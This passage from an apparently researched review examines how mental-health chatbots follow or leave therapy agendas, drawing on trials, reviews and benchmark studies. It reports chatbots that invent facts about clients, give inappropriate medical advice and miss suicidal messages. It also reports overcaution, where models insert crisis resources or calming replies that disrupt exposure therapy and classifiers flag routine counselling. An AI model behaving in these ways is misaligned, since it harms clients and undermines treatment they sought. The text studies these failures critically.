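These findings show that violations can persist after trained counsellors have spent months improving a prompt, but not how much the prompts helped, because every session used a prompted model. Suppose psychologists found a serious fault in 30 of 100 sessions with a CBT prompt. Without the prompt, the same model might have the fault in 60 of 100 sessions, in which case the prompt halved the rate, or in 30, in which case it made no difference. Iftikhar and colleagues' list of violations would be the same in either case.

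The list doesn't contain rates either. The researchers analysed 60 weekly discussions, not the 110 sessions, and were looking for risks. A fault could become one of the 15 whether it came up once or every week. The counsellors also changed their prompts over the 18 months while newer models appeared, so even a clear decline in faults would have had two possible causes.

The peer counsellors played the client themselves and knew where a chatbot was likely to fail, so they could press it there and probably turned up more faults than ordinary use would. But they could also recognise a bad reply and steer the chatbot back, and one described being "knowledgeable enough to redirect it". Dana might accept the same reply and build on it.

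The client's messages in the simulated sessions came from conversations with a human counsellor, so they weren't replies to the model. A real client might have objected to a wrong interpretation, but these messages continued unchanged. The paper also leaves unclear how much of the earlier conversation the model received with each message. If it received only a short excerpt, the test, rather than the model, caused some of the forgetting.

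Iftikhar and colleagues argue that therapy can't be reduced to a language task that better prompting will solve. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the prompts these counsellors wrote didn't make these models safe, and all of the models are now well out of date.

### HopeBot's fixed questionnaire

HopeBot has a very simple agenda. It takes people through the PHQ-9, a questionnaire with nine questions about symptoms of depression, each scored from 0 to 3. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its prompt set the order of the questions and the scoring rules, and discouraged the model from leaving the script.

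A later version runs on GPT-4o and allows more conversation. According to *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025), users can talk freely at first, but the chatbot must start the questionnaire within 20 turns. If an answer is ambiguous, the model has to ask what the person meant instead of guessing a score.

In the spring of 2025, 132 adults in the United Kingdom and China completed the PHQ-9 on their own and then with HopeBot. Their two total scores agreed closely (0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement), and 45% of participants got the same total both times. A chatbot that regularly made up answers would be unlikely to match people's own scores so well.

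But the participants had just answered the same nine questions, so many of them could repeat their answers from memory. HopeBot could also skip a question about sleep, guess the answer correctly and still produce a matching total. Only someone reading the transcripts could tell whether it asked every question in the right order and clarified every vague answer. The researchers excluded 59 of the 191 people who enrolled, mostly for incomplete questionnaires but in 15 cases for answers with too little substance. The remaining participants were probably more patient and articulate than the average user.

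Olisaeloka and colleagues also report a serious failure in which HopeBot responded to testers' simulated suicidal messages with general reassurance and didn't direct them to emergency care. The review doesn't establish whether the instruction to stay on the script caused this. But the failure shows why keeping to the agenda can't be the only measure of success, since a chatbot that answered such a message by moving on to the next question would still have followed its script. The ethics supplement to the GPT-4o study, *Supplementary Material 1*, describes a control outside the questionnaire, in which certain keywords interrupt the session and trigger a prepared message.

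### What researchers usually measure

HopeBot is one of 21 chatbots in Olisaeloka and colleagues' review, which covers studies found up to July 2025. Nine of the studies reported prompt engineering, but they used it for very different purposes, so they can't all be counted as tests of whether prompt rules work. One chatbot's prompt kept it to reminiscence therapy for people with dementia, another's managed an art therapy session, and a third used step-by-step reasoning and a memory of past conversations to reduce hallucinations.

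None of the 21 studies used a standardised or validated instrument to measure hallucinations. The reviewers found the most visible failures in chatbots that relied mainly on prompts, including missing suicidal messages and giving false clinical information. This fits the case for adding controls outside the prompt. But few of the studies monitored harm systematically, so a chatbot could look safe because nobody had checked. These prompt-based chatbots may also have had smaller budgets and weaker models, which would make prompting look less effective than it was.

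Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling*, reviewed 20 studies from January 2020 to May 2025. Nearly all used prompting. Eighteen included sample replies in the prompt, and 18 gave the model a persona, but the reviewers found no systematic measurement of what prompting contributed on its own. They write that chatbots kept track of context better when their prompts included examples, but they also judged the studies too different to compare directly, so this claim needs caution.

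Eleven of the studies scored replies by their similarity to a reference reply or by the variety of their wording. Such scores are easy to calculate but almost useless for detecting invented facts. Suppose the reference reply to Dana is "It sounds hard to open his emails after that review." A chatbot that writes "It sounds hard to open his emails after your last boss fired you" repeats the first eight words and would score well. "What goes through your mind when you see his name?" shares hardly any words with the reference and would score badly, though it is the better reply.

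Human raters assessed replies in 18 of the studies, mostly for qualities such as fluency, empathy and helpfulness. A few studies came closer to measuring adherence. The e-THERAPIST paper, for example, reports that an automatic check found the correct therapeutic approach in 92.6% of the system's replies. This measure is useful, but a reply can use the right approach at the wrong stage or apply it to something the client never said.

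Cho and colleagues state that no study documented a way of reducing hallucinations. But they also mention studies that used prompt constraints and rule-based safeguards, and 15 of the 20 studies used retrieved outside information to guide the model's replies, a common way to keep a model to its sources. Developers most likely added these measures without explaining or testing them as protection against invented facts. Few studies published their prompts in enough detail for others to test them.

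### Symptom improvement in clinical trials

Clinical trials usually measure whether people feel better. That matters most for Dana, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot followed its rules. She might improve because she opened the emails, because her manager left or because writing about the problem helped, even if the chatbot had invented a previous boss. The chatbot could also keep perfectly to a treatment that didn't suit her. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues' simulated depressed clients completed more stages with the controller but gained less relief.

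Reports of good "adherence" in chatbot trials can also be misleading, because the term often means that participants kept using the app, not that the chatbot followed the treatment manual.

Test results can be difficult to interpret, as with Therabot, a chatbot that its developers fine-tuned on CBT transcripts written by experts. Its prompt included instructions to use evidence-based strategies and the conversation history. Sun and colleagues cite its randomised trial as evidence that generative chatbots can treat mental health problems effectively. But Olisaeloka and colleagues report that clinicians supervised every response during the trial and had to step in 13 times to correct problems such as inappropriate medical advice.

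Any improvement in that trial therefore came from a chatbot supervised by clinicians. The 13 interventions are direct evidence that the model sometimes left its permitted role. They don't give a failure rate without the total number of replies, and they include only what the supervisors considered serious enough to correct. A supervisor looking for dangerous advice might well leave a remark about a critical father uncorrected, particularly if they didn't check whether the client had mentioned him.

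The developers of a generative version of Woebot, an established mental health chatbot, tested it before their trial with up to 42 invented users. It passed every time, with no diagnoses, clinical advice or offensive language. In the trial, they recorded four instances of undesired behaviour, including a message that endorsed being hungover, but no serious harm. Even if all 42 conversations in the earlier test were independent and faultless, the true failure rate could have been as high as 7%, at the 95% confidence level. Woebot also passed messages through several filters and a library of prepared answers, so neither result isolates the effect of its prompt.

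Rollwage and colleagues' trial of the Limbic system comes closer to testing adherence, because clinicians scored the system's transcripts on a scale of CBT skills. A high score is better evidence of structured therapy than a fall in symptoms. But the score covers a whole session, so a session can score well for its agenda and homework even if it contains a false statement about the client's past.

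Researchers could measure invented facts and off-topic drift from the transcripts that trials already collect, with participants' consent. Two clinicians could independently check a random sample of replies, marking each claim about the client that the client's earlier messages don't support and each reply that doesn't fit the session goal. The sample would have to be fairly large, because even if they found no invented facts in 300 independently chosen replies, the true rate could still be about 1%. Researchers could then compare the rates with the symptom scores to see whether people who received more invented facts improved less.

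## When the chatbot should leave the agenda

A measure that counts every reply outside the session goal as drift would penalise some of a chatbot's best replies, because clients bring news and a sensible plan can become the wrong one during a session.

### A death in the family

Suppose Dana is testing the thought "he's going to get rid of me", and the chatbot has asked her for evidence against it. She writes, "He did say my last report was fine. Sorry, I'm slow today, my aunt died on Sunday."

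Her first sentence gives the evidence the exercise asked for, so a stage controller checking for it would accept it. The chatbot might then reply, "That's useful evidence. Can you think of anything else?" The reply fits the stage and contains no invented fact, but it ignores the death. Dana would probably feel that nobody was listening. She may also be unable to weigh evidence right now, and if the exercise goes badly she may blame herself.

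The chatbot could abandon the plan instead: "I'm so sorry. Let's forget about your manager. You must have been very close, so tell me about her." This is warmer, but Dana never said they were close, and she mentioned the death only to explain why she was slow. She might prefer to think about something other than the death for half an hour. If the software doesn't save the exercise, she'll also have to start it again.

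A better reply would offer Dana a choice about the rest of the session: "I'm so sorry about your aunt. We could talk about her, carry on with this, or stop for today. What would you like?" If Dana wants to talk about her aunt, the software saves the evidence she has given, marks the exercise as unfinished and replaces the session goal for the day. If she wants to carry on, the chatbot can go more slowly and check how she is at the end. If she writes "I don't mind", it can suggest talking about her aunt for a few minutes and then ask again.

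Renegotiating the agenda at every tangent would break up the session, so the chatbot need only acknowledge a remark about poor sleep and link it back to the emails. In the CALM-IT simulations, the full system redirected clients less often than the systems it was compared with, and clients accepted more of its redirections.

Galovski, Blain and colleagues (2012) tested a version of cognitive processing therapy that formally allowed therapists to leave the agenda. The therapy treats post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) by examining beliefs that formed or grew stronger after the trauma. Therapists added "stressor sessions" when necessary, and treatment length depended on the client's progress. A client could therefore spend a session on a bereavement without losing a session of PTSD treatment.

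### Why therapists drift

Human therapists also leave the agenda, often for weaker reasons than a death. *Therapist drift redux* (Waller and Turner, 2016) defines therapist drift as failing to deliver a treatment, or to deliver it adequately, despite having the training and resources to do so. According to Waller's *Evidence-based treatment and therapist drift* (2009), this usually means a shift from "doing therapies" to "talking therapies". The therapist and client keep discussing the problem, but the therapist stops asking the client to change anything.

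Much of the evidence that Waller and Turner review points to the therapist's own anxiety. A frightened client makes the therapist anxious, so the therapist calms the client or makes the task easier. Both feel better, but the client has again avoided facing the fear. In one experiment, clinicians who had been taught more about the negative consequences of exposure therapy made it less demanding and calmed clients inappropriately. Training that rewards soothing replies could produce the same behaviour in a language model, whether or not the model has anything like anxiety.

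Therapists are also poor judges of their own drift. They tend to attribute it to the client's severe symptoms or lack of motivation, and most rate themselves well above average in skill. Waller and Turner conclude that therapists need judgement to apply a protocol flexibly, but can't use it as a substitute for the protocol.

Other clinicians think this view is too harsh. In *Rethinking therapist drift*, Roscoe argues that some drift may be necessary or beneficial. In his social media poll, 94 of 109 respondents said they blended techniques from other therapies into CBT. This suggests the practice is common, but not that it helps. The clinicians interviewed in *Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Fear of Cancer Recurrence* warn that rigid adherence can lead therapists to discount emotional experiences that matter to the patient and can damage the relationship. *Challenging rigidity in Anorexia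 (treatment, training and supervision)* raises the possibility that strict use of a manual itself causes some treatments to fail.

Person-centred therapists question whether the therapist should set the agenda at all. The psychologist Carl Rogers, who founded the approach, held that clients know best what hurts and which direction to take. The therapist's task is to understand them accurately and accept them unconditionally, which helps them trust their own judgement. On this view, Dana's aunt is the subject of the session as soon as Dana wants to talk about her, and leading Dana back to the emails would teach her that the therapist's priorities matter more than hers. The argument is especially strong for a chatbot, because its agenda may come from a developer who has never met Dana.

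The main objection to following the client's lead is that avoidance is part of many clients' difficulties. Dana avoids her emails, so a chatbot that always followed her lead might never reach them. A good therapeutic relationship also doesn't seem to be the main reason clients improve. Waller and Turner cite correlations of 0.22 and 0.26 between the strength of the relationship and the outcome, which account for only 5% to 7% of the variation in outcomes. They also cite CBT studies in which early improvement strengthened the relationship, so improvement may explain part of even this small correlation.

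### Flexibility within fidelity

A compromise is to decide in advance which parts of a treatment can change. *Integrating cognitive behavioral therapy into music therapy methods* describes the psychologist Philip Kendall's framework, "flexibility within fidelity". The therapist identifies the core components that produce improvement, keeps them, and adapts the rest to the client.

In Dana's case, the core of the treatment is that she tests her belief against evidence and eventually opens the emails. The choice of email, the wording of the exercise and the week she does it can all change. A session about her aunt only postpones the core. The reassurance "I'm sure he values you" is a worse departure from the treatment because it replaces the core, even though it stays on the subject of her manager.

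In *Cognitive processing therapy for posttraumatic stress disorder in first responders and veterans*, Nixon, Forbes and Galovski (2025) tested how such flexibility works. They offered 29 people, nearly all emergency workers, up to 25 weekly sessions. Therapist and client drew a diagram of what had caused the PTSD and what kept it going. If a problem blocked progress or weekly monitoring showed no improvement, therapist and client used the diagram to decide whether to leave the protocol, with advice from the therapist's supervisor. Each departure could last up to five sessions.

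Seven people had moderate or major departures, for reasons that included problem drinking, loss of motivation and suicidal thoughts. Three of them reached remission from PTSD, depression or both, and two more improved meaningfully. One lost the improvement by the three-month follow-up, and one dropped out. The seven needed an average of 16.6 sessions, compared with 9.9 for the others.

These results suggest that a planned departure needn't ruin a treatment. But the trial had only seven people and no control group, so it can't show whether the departures helped. The therapists also had weekly supervision, which most chatbots lack. A developer could reasonably let a chatbot change one session with the client's agreement and require a clinician's approval for anything longer.

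The wider evidence doesn't settle how much flexibility is best. *Focusing on fidelity*, a review of programmes that help people change health behaviours, found the evidence inconclusive on whether adaptations help, harm or make no difference. Departures from the protocol are common in ordinary care. Stirman (2022) cites a review of the records of 131 veterans in PTSD treatment, which found that 62% had at least one change to the protocol.

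### Writing the exceptions

A prompt that ties the chatbot to a stage needs exceptions written as carefully as the stage itself. For Dana's chatbot, a developer might write:

> If the client may be in danger now, stop the exercise and follow the crisis instructions, whatever the stage. If the client reports a major event or asks to stop, acknowledge it, save the exercise and ask how they want to use the session. If new information shows that an earlier stage reached the wrong conclusion, return to that stage. Otherwise, continue.

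The first sentence sets out a crisis route that bypasses the current stage. This route shouldn't depend on the counsellor model alone, because the model may treat a suicidal remark as one more thought to test, as DeepSAGE's policy did. A separate check like the one in MIND-SAFE should run before the stage controller acts on the message.

The second sentence contains a stop rule, which ends an exercise without necessarily ending the conversation. Devilee and colleagues' COMET design puts such rules above the treatment phases, so they apply in every phase. A good stop rule depends on something the software can check, such as a request to stop. In exposure therapy, a rule based on a high distress rating would often end the exercise just as it was starting to work, even though the rating is easy to check.

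The controller may return to an earlier stage when, for example, Dana realises that she fears looking stupid more than losing her job. It should keep the facts she has confirmed and reopen only the conclusion that turned out to be wrong. After a crisis, it should open the next session by asking how she is before resuming where it left off, because the assistant in Min and colleagues' simulations often moved on too early.

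### When the trigger misses or misfires

Crisis triggers can miss a real crisis or raise a false alarm. Suppose Dana writes, "I won't be his problem much longer." She may be planning to resign or to kill herself. A keyword list would miss the second meaning, and the chatbot might go on to ask about her job prospects. If she writes "this job is killing me", the same list might make the chatbot interrupt her with an emergency number. That error is less dangerous, but she may learn to avoid strong language, which would make a real crisis harder to detect.

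Even a fairly accurate trigger will often raise false alarms, because few messages describe a crisis. Suppose 10 in every 2,000 messages do, and the trigger catches 90% of them but also reacts to 5% of the rest. It will catch 9 real crises and raise about 100 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alarms will be real.

When a message is ambiguous, the chatbot should therefore first ask directly, "When you say that, do you mean leaving the job, or are you thinking about ending your life?" If the message clearly states immediate danger, the chatbot should go straight to the crisis route. Asking the question does little harm when the alarm is false, and it can reveal a crisis that Dana only hinted at.

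### Safety replies during exposure therapy

Safety replies are especially risky in prolonged exposure, where calming clients too soon interrupts their account of the trauma. Clients have to stay with the distress long enough to learn that they can bear it. They often speak in the present tense, as if the event were happening now, while the therapist says little except to encourage them and occasionally ask them to rate their distress.

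*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* tested four models on 250 turns from synthetic therapy sessions of this kind. GPT-5.4 classified 12 turns as routine, 57 as distress, 175 as close to a crisis and 6 as imminent risk. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored each reply on six criteria, including whether it acknowledged the client's distress and whether it suited the treatment.

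In one turn, a client relives a car crash, frozen and facing oncoming traffic. The reference reply only asks for a distress rating, but Qwen 3.5 told the client they were safe in the room and asked them to take a slow breath. This resembles a known human error. *Correlates of Therapist Drift* notes that controlled breathing can become a safety behaviour, which a patient relies on instead of learning that the fear is tolerable. When another client recalled a hostage situation, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite told them to obey the authorities at the scene. The judges found 49 cases in which Gemini treated a memory as a present emergency.

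The researchers then gave the same models 146 CBT exercises in challenging unhelpful thoughts. They also made 29 harder versions by adding distress, such as thoughts of self-harm, to ordinary problems like housework or sleep. The table shows results from the 175 near-crisis exposure turns, the crisis resources inserted across all exposure turns, and the safety content judges flagged in the harder CBT exercises.

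| Model | Acknowledged distress (0–1) | Suited exposure therapy (0–1) | Cases of inserted crisis resources | Safety content in harder CBT exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 2 | 31% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 1.00 | 0.61 | 83 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.00 | 0.62 | 139 | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.90 | 0.48 | 50 | 0% |

The study's most useful finding is the gap between the first two columns of scores. Three of the models nearly always acknowledged distress, so they would have passed a test of empathy, but many of their replies would have interrupted the treatment.

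The paper gives more weight to a sharp drop in suitability scores at imminent risk, where three of the four models scored between 0.22 and 0.33. That result is based on six turns, and the paper gives two different scores for Sonnet, 0.72 in one table and 0.33 in another. One of the six turns is the hostage memory, although the category was supposed to cover acute suicidal thoughts and self-harm. GPT-5.4 may have made the same mistake as Gemini when it sorted the turns.

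No clinician checked the scores, and the judges disagreed. Opus rated 52% of replies suitable and GPT-5.4 rated 90% suitable, apparently because GPT-5.4 judged them as ordinary supportive conversation. The phrase "you are safe", which the paper treats as a protocol violation, appeared in 34% of Sonnet's replies, yet Sonnet scored highest.

The paper attributes the suggestions of emergency help to safety training, but it didn't compare models with and without that training. It also reports no system prompt for the exposure test. Suggesting emergency help is a reasonable response to someone describing an assault in the present tense if the model hasn't been told it is delivering exposure therapy. A clear instruction stating the stage of therapy might have prevented many of these replies.

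The CBT results allow a different interpretation from the paper's. Its prompt barred crisis resources unless the client expressed imminent danger, and the judges marked Sonnet down for interference. Sonnet typically acknowledged the client's thoughts of self-harm, completed the exercise and then checked on their safety, which many therapists would consider good practice. Qwen and Gemini, which the paper calls robust, triggered no safety flags. It is hard to see why a chatbot should score better for helping a client with housework after the client mentions self-harm.

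In the paper's figures, Sonnet interfered less than any other model in exposure therapy and more than any other in CBT, which contradicts the paper's claim that the models ranked in the same order in both treatments. A developer can't assume that a model that handles one treatment well will handle another well.

### Moderation systems on therapy transcripts

Many chatbots also pass messages through a moderation system, a separate classifier that flags harmful content. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether these systems would block legitimate therapy. They ran OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma five times each on 258 counselling transcripts and used the majority verdict for each transcript. Earlier researchers had rated 154 of the transcripts as high quality and 104 as low.

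The systems mostly erred by missing harmful content. OpenAI's system caught 9% of the content that human annotators had marked as harmful, ShieldGemma caught 3% and Llama Guard caught 34%. On balanced accuracy, which averages the share of harmful content caught and the share of acceptable content let through, all three scored between 0.51 and 0.53, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

Llama Guard caught more harmful content than the others because it flagged 28% of the material, while they flagged 1% or 2%. About 90% of its flags were for "specialized advice", which covers medical, legal and financial guidance. A counsellor's routine suggestion can fall into this category, so a chatbot that used Llama Guard to decide when to leave the agenda might stop during ordinary homework and still miss most of the harmful content.

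Kim and colleagues also trained a small Mistral model on expert evaluations of counselling answers. It caught 51% of the harmful content with a balanced accuracy of 0.58, which is better but still far too low for a crisis trigger.

The exact figures need caution because the paper describes its target in two different ways. The annotators marked transcripts for sensitive content such as violence and self-harm, but the paper presents the results as detecting toxic replies by therapists. Clients are meant to be able to discuss self-harm in therapy, and a counsellor can be cruel without mentioning any sensitive subject. Two annotators both labelled the first 25 transcripts, with reasonable agreement (0.64, where 1 is perfect), then divided up the rest. The study tested the classifiers on their own, so it doesn't show what a complete chatbot would have done.

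### Measuring justified departures

A drift measure can separate a justified departure from a lapse if it records the circumstances as well as the change of subject. Wiltsey Stirman, Baumann and Miller (2019), in *The FRAME*, provide a suitable scheme, which researchers use to report changes to established treatments. It records whether a change was planned, who decided on it, the reason for it and whether it preserved the core of the treatment. It also separates a brief detour from one that takes up the rest of the session. Applied to three of the chatbot's possible departures with Dana, it might look like this:

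| Question | Sleep tips | Agreed session about her aunt | "I'm sure he values you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted it? | A passing remark | A death in the family | Her fear of dismissal |
| Who decided? | The counsellor model | Dana | The counsellor model |
| Did it preserve the core? | No, the emails were dropped | Yes, the exercise was postponed | No, reassurance replaced the test |
| Did the work resume? | No | Yes, in the next session | No |
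| Verdict | Lapse | Justified | Lapse, although on topic |

Dana's agreement can't always be required, since a crisis route may have to start without it. An unplanned change isn't automatically a lapse either, because nobody can plan for a death. Where neither theory nor evidence shows whether an element is essential, Wiltsey Stirman and colleagues use the code "unknown", which is better than forcing reviewers to guess.

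The reason for leaving the agenda should come from the client's messages before the departure, not from an explanation the counsellor model writes afterwards. Therapists readily blame their drift on the client, and a model can produce an equally plausible excuse. Reviewers, whether clinicians or judge models, also need the treatment manual. Without it, they may reward warmth, as GPT-5.4 apparently did.

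The measure must also count the times when the chatbot should have left the agenda and didn't. Suppose clinicians read 100 sessions and find 25 moments that called for a departure. If a chatbot leaves the agenda 40 times, 20 of them at those moments, half its departures are lapses, but it responds to 80% of the moments that called for one. A chatbot that never leaves the agenda would have no lapses but would miss all 25 moments.
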